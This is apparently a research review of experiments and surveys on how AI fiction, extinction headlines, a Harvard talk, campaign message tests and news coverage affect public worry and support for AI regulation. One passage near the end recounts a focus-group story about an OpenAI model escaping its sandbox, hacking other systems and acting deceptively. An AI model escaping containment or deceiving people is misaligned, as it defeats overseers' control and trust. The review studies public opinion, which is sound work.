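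The fiction didn't reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, which critics of gloomy stories often fear it will. The experiments also didn't show that anyone would take part in violence, and Jones and Paris think it highly unlikely that a dystopian story alone would send people into the streets. The participants became more accepting of radical action by others, which is different from being concerned about a danger or being willing to act themselves.

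These results make it risky to predict a film's political effect from how frightening it is. The real, violent protest footage changed little, while a fictional rebellion changed what people considered justified. A film about AI might likewise affect opinion mainly through whom it blames and what its heroes do.

### Films about machines taking over

Kumar and Rukmini (2024) came closer to testing films about an AI catastrophe. According to Pintér, 128 engineering students answered questions after watching science fiction films and reading an article about how humans and robots interact. Nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic, and about half expected life with superintelligent machines to make society more anxious. But Pintér points out that nobody knows what the students thought beforehand. Engineering students may already have expected a great deal of machines before seeing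 the films, and the article could have influenced them as much as the films did.

Appel and colleagues' design would suit this question well if researchers replaced *Robot and Frank* with a film about an AI disaster and used a similar disaster film without AI as the control. They could ask viewers about their fear of AI and their support for a pause, a ban or safety standards on the night of the screening and again two weeks later. The fear might fade while the policy views remained, or viewers might stay frightened without ever wanting new rules.

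## Whether extinction headlines crowd out concern about present harms

News stories about AI causing human extinction describe much the same catastrophe as films about machines taking over, but present it as a real possibility. Some critics expect these stories to draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and wrongful arrests, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in experiments with 10,800 people. Extinction headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but had no consistent effect on how they judged present harms. The experiments didn't include the legislators, funders and editors whom many of the critics have in mind.

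### What the critics claim

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* soon ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main objections. The first is that doomsday talk encourages nations to race to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

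Alex Hanna, a research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argued along similar lines in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They cite harms including deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse company labs of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and warn that "the broader public and regulatory agencies must not fall for this maneuver". Bender made the argument again in May 2026, telling the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

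If the critics are right, even sincere extinction warnings do harm, because campaigning for a pause on AI development would make it harder to pass rules on facial recognition or biased hiring software. If the critics are wrong, campaigns for both kinds of rule can run at the same time without hurting each other.

Price and Connelly consider it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Whether they can is a factual question that researchers can test. Price and Connelly add that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This point is about how much attention extinction deserves, and it would stand even if that attention came at the expense of other problems.

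The opposing view, which psychologists call the finite pool of worry, is that when people worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the arrival of COVID-19 in the United States, Italy and China as a natural experiment. As people paid more attention to the virus and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry less about it. "Distraction" could therefore mean that people stop worrying about discrimination by AI, or that they still worry but hear and think about it less. A survey that asks people to rate the problem would detect only the first.

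### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi showed each of three groups five headlines with short opening texts. One group saw only stories about existential threats, another only stories about present harms, and the third only stories about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the style of the *New York Times*. The experiments therefore tested sober news reports, and the same stories with a picture of the Terminator might have had different effects.

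The first study took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, an online panel, in samples balanced for ideology and gender.

Participants in the first study rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, but they later suspected it mixed up how probable a problem is with how serious it would be. In the second study, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study included all three measures.

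The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average answer. A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. A value of 0.00 means below 0.005.

| What people judged | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
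| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and the result was replicated in a second sample. Relative to the scale's length, the increase on the ten-point scale was just over half as large, so the size of the effect depends partly on how researchers measure it.

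Seven of the ten effects in the table concern present harms, and six of those are increases. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms were somewhat more likely but would matter less if they happened. Perhaps biased software seems minor to someone who has just read five stories about the end of humanity. That would be a real form of distraction, so it matters whether the drop was due to chance.

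### Correcting for many tests

Even if the headlines had no effects at all, about one test in twenty would give a P value below the usual limit of 0.05 by luck. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they wrote them down before collecting the data, and 27 of these belonged to the second study. If every one of the 27 were false and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be

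1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%

Correcting for multiple tests makes it harder for any single result to count as statistically significant. The simplest correction multiplies each P value by the number of tests, so with 27 tests the original value has to be below about 0.0019. Hoes and Gilardi don't name their method in the main article, but it must have been less strict, because it raised a P value of 0.27 only to 0.56. It still moved the 0.42-point drop from clearly significant to just above the usual limit of 0.05, with a P value of 0.051.

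Such corrections guard against reporting effects that don't exist. But the main conclusion here is that an effect doesn't exist, and a stricter standard makes that conclusion easier to reach. A corrected P value of 0.051 is also hardly different from 0.049, so the correction alone is not a good reason to dismiss the drop.

The third study is a better reason for doubt. It asked the same question and found an increase of 0.11 points. A P value of 0.45 corresponds to an effect about 0.76 times its standard error, which puts the standard error at roughly 0.15. The range of plausible true effects is then

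0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about −0.18 to +0.40

A fall of 0.42 points lies well outside this range. By the same calculation, a fall of more than about 0.2 points is also unlikely for the third study's other ten-point ratings of present harms. These null results are fairly informative, whereas Carpenter's survey on killer robots could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points.

The results of the second and third studies still differ by more than chance would usually produce. The second included British participants, and each person rated one randomly chosen present harm, whereas people in the third rated all of them. Rating several harms in a row may have made people think about each one more carefully, or the British may have reacted differently from the Americans. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points.

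The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further than Hoes and Gilardi, arguing that the extinction headlines clearly increased concern about present harms. Most of the estimates point that way, but only the first study's is significant after correction. The evidence against a large distraction effect is much stronger than the evidence that worry about extinction increases worry about present harms.

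### What the ratings measured

In the third study, people rated existential risks as much less likely than present harms but about equal in impact. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are more concerned about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that the ratings show only that people think extinction is less likely, and that everyone should think so because the present harms are already happening.

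The equal impact ratings are strange, because human extinction would presumably matter more than misinformation or lost jobs. Some participants may not have taken extinction seriously, which may also explain the low risk rating for AI destroying humanity in Brauner and colleagues' German survey. If so, a more vivid story might distract people from present harms more than a headline would.

The experiment also leaves part of the critics' argument untested. It compared people who read about extinction with a control group who read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about facial recognition, and readers then miss what that story would have taught them. A closer test would give everyone the same number of headlines and vary how many were about extinction. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of public extinction warnings, so any lasting effect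 of those warnings would already have affected every group.

The studies tested only whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms. A commenter on the same post pointed out that talk of present harms might still reduce concern about extinction.

The results most useful for AI policy are missing. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the first study whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it, and asked those in the second about their support for AI governance and policies. The main article doesn't report how the headlines affected these answers, and a search for the results elsewhere found nothing. The data are in a public archive, so other researchers should be able to calculate the effects.

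Without those results, the experiments are evidence only about what people believe AI might do. Thinking AI is more dangerous may not make people want stricter rules, and may be even less likely to make them campaign. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that messages centred on existential risk haven't produced sustained public mobilisation.

### A talk about extinction at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a longer exposure than five headlines, which take a minute or two to read. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience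 asked questions afterward.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. Estimates changed most among people who knew least about the subject.

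| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Among people who came to the talk, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70 percent of US voters agreed with the same statement, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The attendees were clearly not typical even of Harvard, and someone who chooses to spend an evening on a book with that title may be unusually open to its argument.

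There was also no control group. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift, but the ratio only compares two hypotheses about the 35 people who changed their answers: that they were equally likely to move up or down, or that each had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, which matches the proportion who did. It does not show why they moved. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the matched sample would exaggerate the shift.

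A fairer test would invite people at random to this talk or to one on another subject, survey everyone again some weeks later, and ask about discrimination, surveillance and jobs. The Harvard survey suggests that an hour of argument can raise belief in extinction among interested newcomers, but it did not ask about those other worries, so it cannot show whether they shrank.

### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

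Much of the distraction argument concerns institutions. Committees hold a limited number of hearings, foundations have fixed budgets, and newspapers have room for only a few front-page stories, so all of them could neglect present harms while the public stays just as worried about them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) treat Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open whether extinction talk affects political agendas, funding and the attention of regulators. Hoes also limited her claim, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

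Swoboda and colleagues found few signs that extinction warnings had distracted institutions from present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, although such warnings had been prominent for months. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding, and Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment boom more simply than fear of extinction does.

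One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, so the group isn't entirely neutral. The larger problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without the extinction warnings. The executive order might have gone further on discrimination, or there might have been no order at all. Rising interest in AI after ChatGPT could also have increased attention to every kind of harm, hiding a modest loss of attention to one of them.

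Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator with money for only one project would have to choose. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* assumes such limits when it welcomes policymakers' move away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, on the grounds that resources are scarce and other risks are more urgent.

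The idea that companies use extinction talk to escape regulation is harder to believe. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, frightening people about a product is a risky way to avoid rules for it. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, Americans who saw the most risk in AI were also the most likely to want it slowed or banned. Companies might still gain if the fear led governments to regulate only future systems, but Newsom came closer to regulating present products and leaving future systems alone.

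The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, no longer argues that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he said he had been wrong about distraction both in individual opinion and among the coalitions that lobby for policies. He had seen many cases since the 2023 executive order in which the AI safety and AI ethics camps benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one informed observer's impression, but it carries some weight because he gave up his own earlier position.

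*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on US state legislators. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to send about 7,300 legislators one of six emails each, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others offered expert information. A control email only introduced the organisation. The researchers measured engagement by recording who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar on AI. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the control email and worked as well as expert information. Legislators responded as much to social and ethical issues as to economic competition.

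None of the emails mentioned extinction, and clicking on a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill. But the same method could test the distraction hypothesis on legislators, the group its proponents think it matters most for. Researchers could send some legislators a story about extinction and others a story unrelated to AI, then offer all of them a briefing on facial recognition and wrongful arrests. If extinction stories distract legislators from present harms, those who received one would be less likely to sign up.

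## Which AI dangers move people to act or to back regulation

When researchers asked Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, warnings about jobs and children did best and warnings about extinction did worst. But that ranking only compares the messages with one another. In experiments that measured support for regulation, warnings about AI usually raised it slightly. In a petition experiment, only about one in fourteen of the people who said they would sign did so.

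### Eighteen messages on six themes

The ranking comes from *From catastrophic to concrete*, which the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, wrote with the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about three messages on each of six themes. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

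The researchers used best-worst scaling, in which people don't rate each message but repeatedly pick the best and the worst of a few. A question might look like this (the wordings are illustrations, not messages from the test):

| Message | Most likely to make me act | Least likely to make me act |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | ✓ | |
| Chatbots could harm children | | |
| AI could make the rich richer | | |
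| AI could wipe out humanity | | ✓ |

This answer gives the order of five of the six possible pairs of messages. It places jobs above the other three, and children and inequality above extinction, but doesn't show how children and inequality compare. Each person answered 15 such questions with messages chosen at random, so they saw each message about three times (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3). Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample, so the broad order of the themes is unlikely to be due to chance.

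The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

A score of zero means that people chose the message as best and as worst equally often.

| Theme | Result | Most receptive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
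| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest people |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24 |

Existential risk came last or second to last among the six themes in most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" therefore isn't quite right.

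Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where people disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero. CFG concludes that the theme matters more than the style of the message, but three attempts can't rule out a better message about extinction.

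### What it means to come last

Each question asks people to pick one best and one worst message, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people to act. Suppose the jobs message raised someone's chance of signing a petition by 10 percentage points, the children message by 9, the inequality message by 8 and the extinction message by 7. That person would pick the extinction message as the worst, even though it worked nearly as well as the others. They would give the same answer if the increases were 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

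The test supports the conclusion that a campaign with room for only one message to the general public should probably not choose extinction as its theme. It had no control group, so it can't support CFG's broader conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

The test also relied on people's predictions of what would move them, which CFG's own focus groups give a reason to doubt. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, the top theme, but rarely connected political action with the risk to their own job. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

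The ranking also does not show what worries people most. In a survey that CFG's partner Seismic ran in five countries in June 2025, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60 percent) than about its effect on jobs (57 percent). Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked people to rate 16 worries about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were rated highest, and none of the three was a theme in the message test.

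All four authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy and communication, and the paper argues for a public movement on AI. They present the test as validating a strategy they had already drawn from earlier surveys, which is a reason for caution. But they consider the risk of extinction real and want governments to reduce it, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last.

### Three explanations for extinction's low rank

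CFG offers three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail to mobilise people. The first comes from terror management theory, according to which people reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. They may therefore dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

Second, people have a poor intuition for exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but people tend to guess far less. If they can't imagine how quickly AI could improve once it helps build its successors, a forecast of catastrophe within a few years will seem unrealistic.

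The third is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people have had a job and many have children, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. CFG adds that films such as *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* give people something to compare a takeover with, but may make it seem to belong with superhero villains rather than in serious policy debate.

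The message test didn't examine any of these explanations directly, and CFG acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. The ranking best fits the third explanation, since the top two themes are close to everyday life. But job losses are also more likely than extinction, would come sooner and seem easier for a government to address. A better test would keep the danger the same and vary only how personal the message is.

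The explanation that thoughts of death make people disengage fits the results less well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction must also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. When focus groups discussed children, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, so thoughts of death evidently didn't stop them from engaging with the subject.

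Poor intuition for exponential growth would also make people underestimate how soon AI could take their jobs, so it can't easily explain why one theme ranked first and the other last.

A simpler possibility is that people consider extinction unlikely. CFG cites several surveys that found this, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also rated existential risks as much less likely than present harms. Someone who doubts that a disaster will happen has little reason to sign a petition about it, whatever they feel about death. This would mean that extinction warnings could become more motivating if people came to believe them.

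### How much warnings change support for regulation

Several experiments have focused on job losses. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed some people news about technology's impact on routine work and others news about its impact on white-collar work. They expected both kinds of news to increase support for regulation compared with a placebo, especially among people whose own type of job was affected. The average effects were modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly.

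People may need some knowledge of technology to see how a news story about AI relates to their own work. However, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which reports a larger experiment on job losses, found no significant difference between people who knew more and less about AI. The two studies measured different things, but their conflicting findings are a reason not to rely on the earlier result for knowledgeable people until someone repeats it.

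Warnings about the environment also have a small effect on support for regulation. Brodeur and colleagues told some participants that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. This increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers tested only for an increase, as they had predicted (P = 0.027). Testing for a change in either direction would have given a P value of about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 limit. Messages about AI's environmental benefits reduced support by 4.2 points, but this could be chance even when testing only for a decrease (P = 0.069).

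In another experiment, conducted in May 2024 with about 3,000 Americans, some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on the harm AI could do to jobs, health care, public safety and education, while a comparison group read only a definition of AI. Those who read the article rated the importance of federal regulation 0.21 points higher on a seven-point scale. An upbeat article on the same subjects had no significant effect on views of regulation.

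In both experiments, the warnings changed beliefs about AI much more than they changed support for rules. The table shows each effect as a percentage of the length of its scale.

| Warning | Change in beliefs about AI's impact | Change in views on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 14.7% more negative | 2.7% more supportive |
| Several everyday harms | 13.3% more negative | 3.5% more supportive |

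One reason may be that many people already wanted regulation. In Brodeur and colleagues' control group, support for stricter environmental rules averaged 42 on the scale from −100 to 100, which leaves less room for an increase. Another reason may be that hopeful people often want regulation too, as Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey suggested, so making someone less hopeful may change little.

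The effect of the mock article is also hard to attribute to any one danger, since the article covered several. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but couldn't do the same for the comparison group, which had no article to read, so that group probably included more people who were rushing.

### Do warnings about extinction increase support for regulation?

The evidence on extinction and regulation is much weaker. In a pilot study that Noah Wilson describes on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 56 percent said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal AI regulation, and 52 percent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. These changes are self-reported, and many people will say that an article influenced them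 if a researcher asks. Still, the result gives little reason to think that everyone shuts out messages about catastrophe.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman et al., 2021), which also used pictures of menacing film AIs, tested a warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55 percent among people who read the warning and 58 percent among those who read no message. But the experiment tested only a very brief and mixed message, since the warning was a single sentence that also mentioned other dangers.

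None of these experiments compared support for the same law among people given a message about extinction, people given one about jobs, and a control group. Researchers therefore can't yet say that warnings about jobs build more support for regulation than warnings about extinction do. The message test shows only which warning people think would motivate them more.

### From support to signatures

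Unlike most researchers, Battiston and colleagues gave people a real petition to sign. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three versions of an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, and a control group read nothing. The pessimistic version warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one promised growth and new jobs, and the balanced one combined the two.

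People then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows by how many percentage points each statement raised or lowered these shares.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
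|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant effect |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The warning about jobs made people more likely to want politicians to act, but not more willing to sign. The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is true only of the other two statements.

The warning also did little to increase support for particular policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support slightly and by similar amounts for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. Just reading about the subject may have made people more inclined to tick policies on a list. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in what they wanted politicians to do.

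At the end of the main survey, participants could follow a link to Change.org and sign the petition they had chosen. Almost 43 percent of the whole sample had said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did. Some may have lost interest by then, and others may not have wanted to put their names on a public website. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning about jobs led more people to sign.

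The message test asked people what would make them act. If people overestimate their willingness to sign by a factor of fourteen, the message they call most motivating may not produce the most signatures. The test also averaged everyone's choices, but only a small minority acts. A message about extinction could rank last with the public as a whole and still work best for the 3 percent who sign.

In its paper, CFG tries to identify the people most likely to act. One group in the five-country survey, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", are keen users of AI who go to protests much more often than average and fear for their own jobs. Another group, the "World Guardians", often sign petitions and worry more about society than about their own jobs, and more than half of them worry about AI making decisions in war. The two groups might well respond to different messages, but the researchers didn't run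 the message test on either.

### Fear for oneself and fear for others

Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement increased demand for political intervention without making people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs. People seem to have been thinking about the effects on society. This result doesn't fit well with CFG's argument that personal relevance is what moves people, which implies that warnings about jobs should work by making people fear for their own.

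Other experiments suggest that personal risk affects support for some policies. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Anelli and co-authors in which workers watched videos of AI performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for restrictive policies, including AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. By contrast, Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that giving US workers information about the probability of losing their jobs changed how much taxation and how many government handouts they wanted.

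Warnings about job losses may also do political harm. The AlphaGalileo press release *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes research by Andreas Raff, Christoph Fuchs and colleagues. Raff warns that a public debate focused heavily on job losses could have unintended side effects for democracy. This risk matters for campaigns that need people to trust politicians with new powers over AI.

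### From everyday harms to catastrophe

CFG's strategy is to mobilise people over jobs and children, then direct the pressure towards rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, suicides linked to chatbots have angered the public and led more people to search for "AI regulation". That anger could produce laws that require safety tests before release and independent audits, and impose liability for harm. The same tests and audits could later cover systems capable of causing a disaster.

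CFG admits that this might not happen. A government could respond to the suicides with age limits or parental controls, which would satisfy the public without addressing catastrophic risks. The danger people have in mind probably affects which rules seem sensible to them. A parent worried about a chatbot has no particular reason to ask for audits of the most powerful models. The message test didn't cover which policies people would want.

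A campaign can also present several dangers in sequence. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions with dials. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one story in support of safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and data centres. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and had hacked others and acted deceptively, before turning to future catastrophes.

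These results suggest that people will listen to a warning about catastrophe if it follows from problems they already recognise. But focus groups are not representative samples, and people who react favourably on a dial may not support a law. An experiment could test this by giving some people the whole story, others the story without the catastrophe, and others the catastrophe alone. Campaigners would gain nothing by including the catastrophe if the whole story produced no more support for safety standards than the version without it.

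## How experts, news coverage and incidents spread alarm about AI

Campaign messages are only a small part of what people hear about AI, alongside warnings from famous scientists, news reports and, increasingly, accounts of AI systems doing things nobody authorised. The social amplification framework treats all of these as signals, which people and institutions strengthen or weaken as they pass them on. In the 2010s, alarm about AI spread mainly because well-known people voiced it. By 2026 there were real incidents too, and one quickly influenced the Australian government's plans for AI law. Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI, but the polls can't show which events, if any, caused this.

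### Warnings before accidents

Alarm about AI didn't begin with an accident, as it did with Three Mile Island, the standard example of amplification. Researchers who analysed Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 found that the link between AI and risk became prominent only after late 2014, and that people mostly had existential risk in mind. The researchers attributed this to public statements by experts, not to any disaster. In December 2014, for example, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race.

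In the original framework, experts are one of the stations that interpret news of an event, but in this case their statements were the event itself. The secondary effects also differed from those of a nuclear accident because they included new companies and research institutes, which the researchers counted as good or neutral.

The Twitter study has important limits, because people who post about AI are not typical of the public and a post that mentions AI and extinction may be making fun of the idea. The researchers also didn't trace how the warnings spread from user to user, so the case for the experts' influence rests largely on timing. Two films about dangerous AI, *Ex Machina* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, also reached cinemas in the first half of 2015, and they may have kept people talking about the subject after the experts had raised it.

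### Korean news and its readers

If news coverage spreads alarm, we would expect readers to worry about the dangers that journalists write about. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, looked for this pattern in South Korea. They collected 56,468 articles on generative AI that appeared on Naver, the country's largest news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024, along with up to ten of the most-liked reader comments on each, 68,393 in total.

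Software sorted the articles and comments by topic. The six largest topics in the articles were all about business, technology and the stock market, and the largest in the comments was short selling. Neither the articles nor the comments were mainly about danger, though the comments were gloomier, with complaints about fraud, cryptocurrency losses and fake news. One reader called ChatGPT a human-made disaster in the making and said it reminded them of *The Terminator*.

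Kim and Jung then measured how closely each topic matched 22 known risks of generative AI. Software turned the description of each risk, and the text of each topic, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a risk A and a topic B, the match is

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so that a long text doesn't score higher just for being long. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The table shows which risks ranked in the top five for the news, the comments and the Korean government's guidelines, with the score of the best match in brackets.

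| Risk | News articles | Comments | Government guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2nd (0.558) | 1st (0.507) | – |
| Industry disruption | 3rd (0.518) | 2nd (0.506) | – |
| Governance | 4th (0.510) | 3rd (0.492) | – |
| Cybersecurity | 1st (0.576) | – | – |
| False outputs | 5th (0.508) | – | 2nd |
| Jobs | – | 4th (0.483) | – |
| Leaks of sensitive information | – | 5th (0.482) | 1st |
| Privacy | – | – | 3rd |
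| Intellectual property | – | – | 4th |
| Bias | – | – | 5th |

Kim and Jung conclude that the public and the media saw different risks, and that the media had limited power to amplify risks. But the news and the comments share three of their top five risks, while the government's list differs from both. In the comments, the scores for jobs and leaks are below 0.5, the minimum that Kim and Jung treat as meaningful. Cybersecurity is missing from the comments' top five in the table, although it came second in the comments when they averaged each risk's scores over all topics.

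The scores measure what a text is about, not how worried its author is, so an article praising a company's security would still match "cybersecurity". The list of 22 risks doesn't include extinction, so the study can't show whether warnings about it reached Korean readers. The study does suggest that people don't simply repeat the news, because many readers wrote about their shares even though they could comment only on stories that editors chose to publish.

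### What people searched for

Searches are a better sign of what people want to know, because people make them unprompted. CFG compared worldwide Google searches for three phrases between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. They rose a little in late May 2023, with the release of the statement on extinction risk, but hardly changed when governments held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November.

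Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more. They peaked after reports of three deaths: a Belgian man in April 2023, Sewell Setzer in October 2024 and Adam Raine in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" had been near zero until the reports about Raine, when they rose too. CFG takes this as evidence that a concrete, personal story makes people think about rules in a way that warnings of extinction don't.

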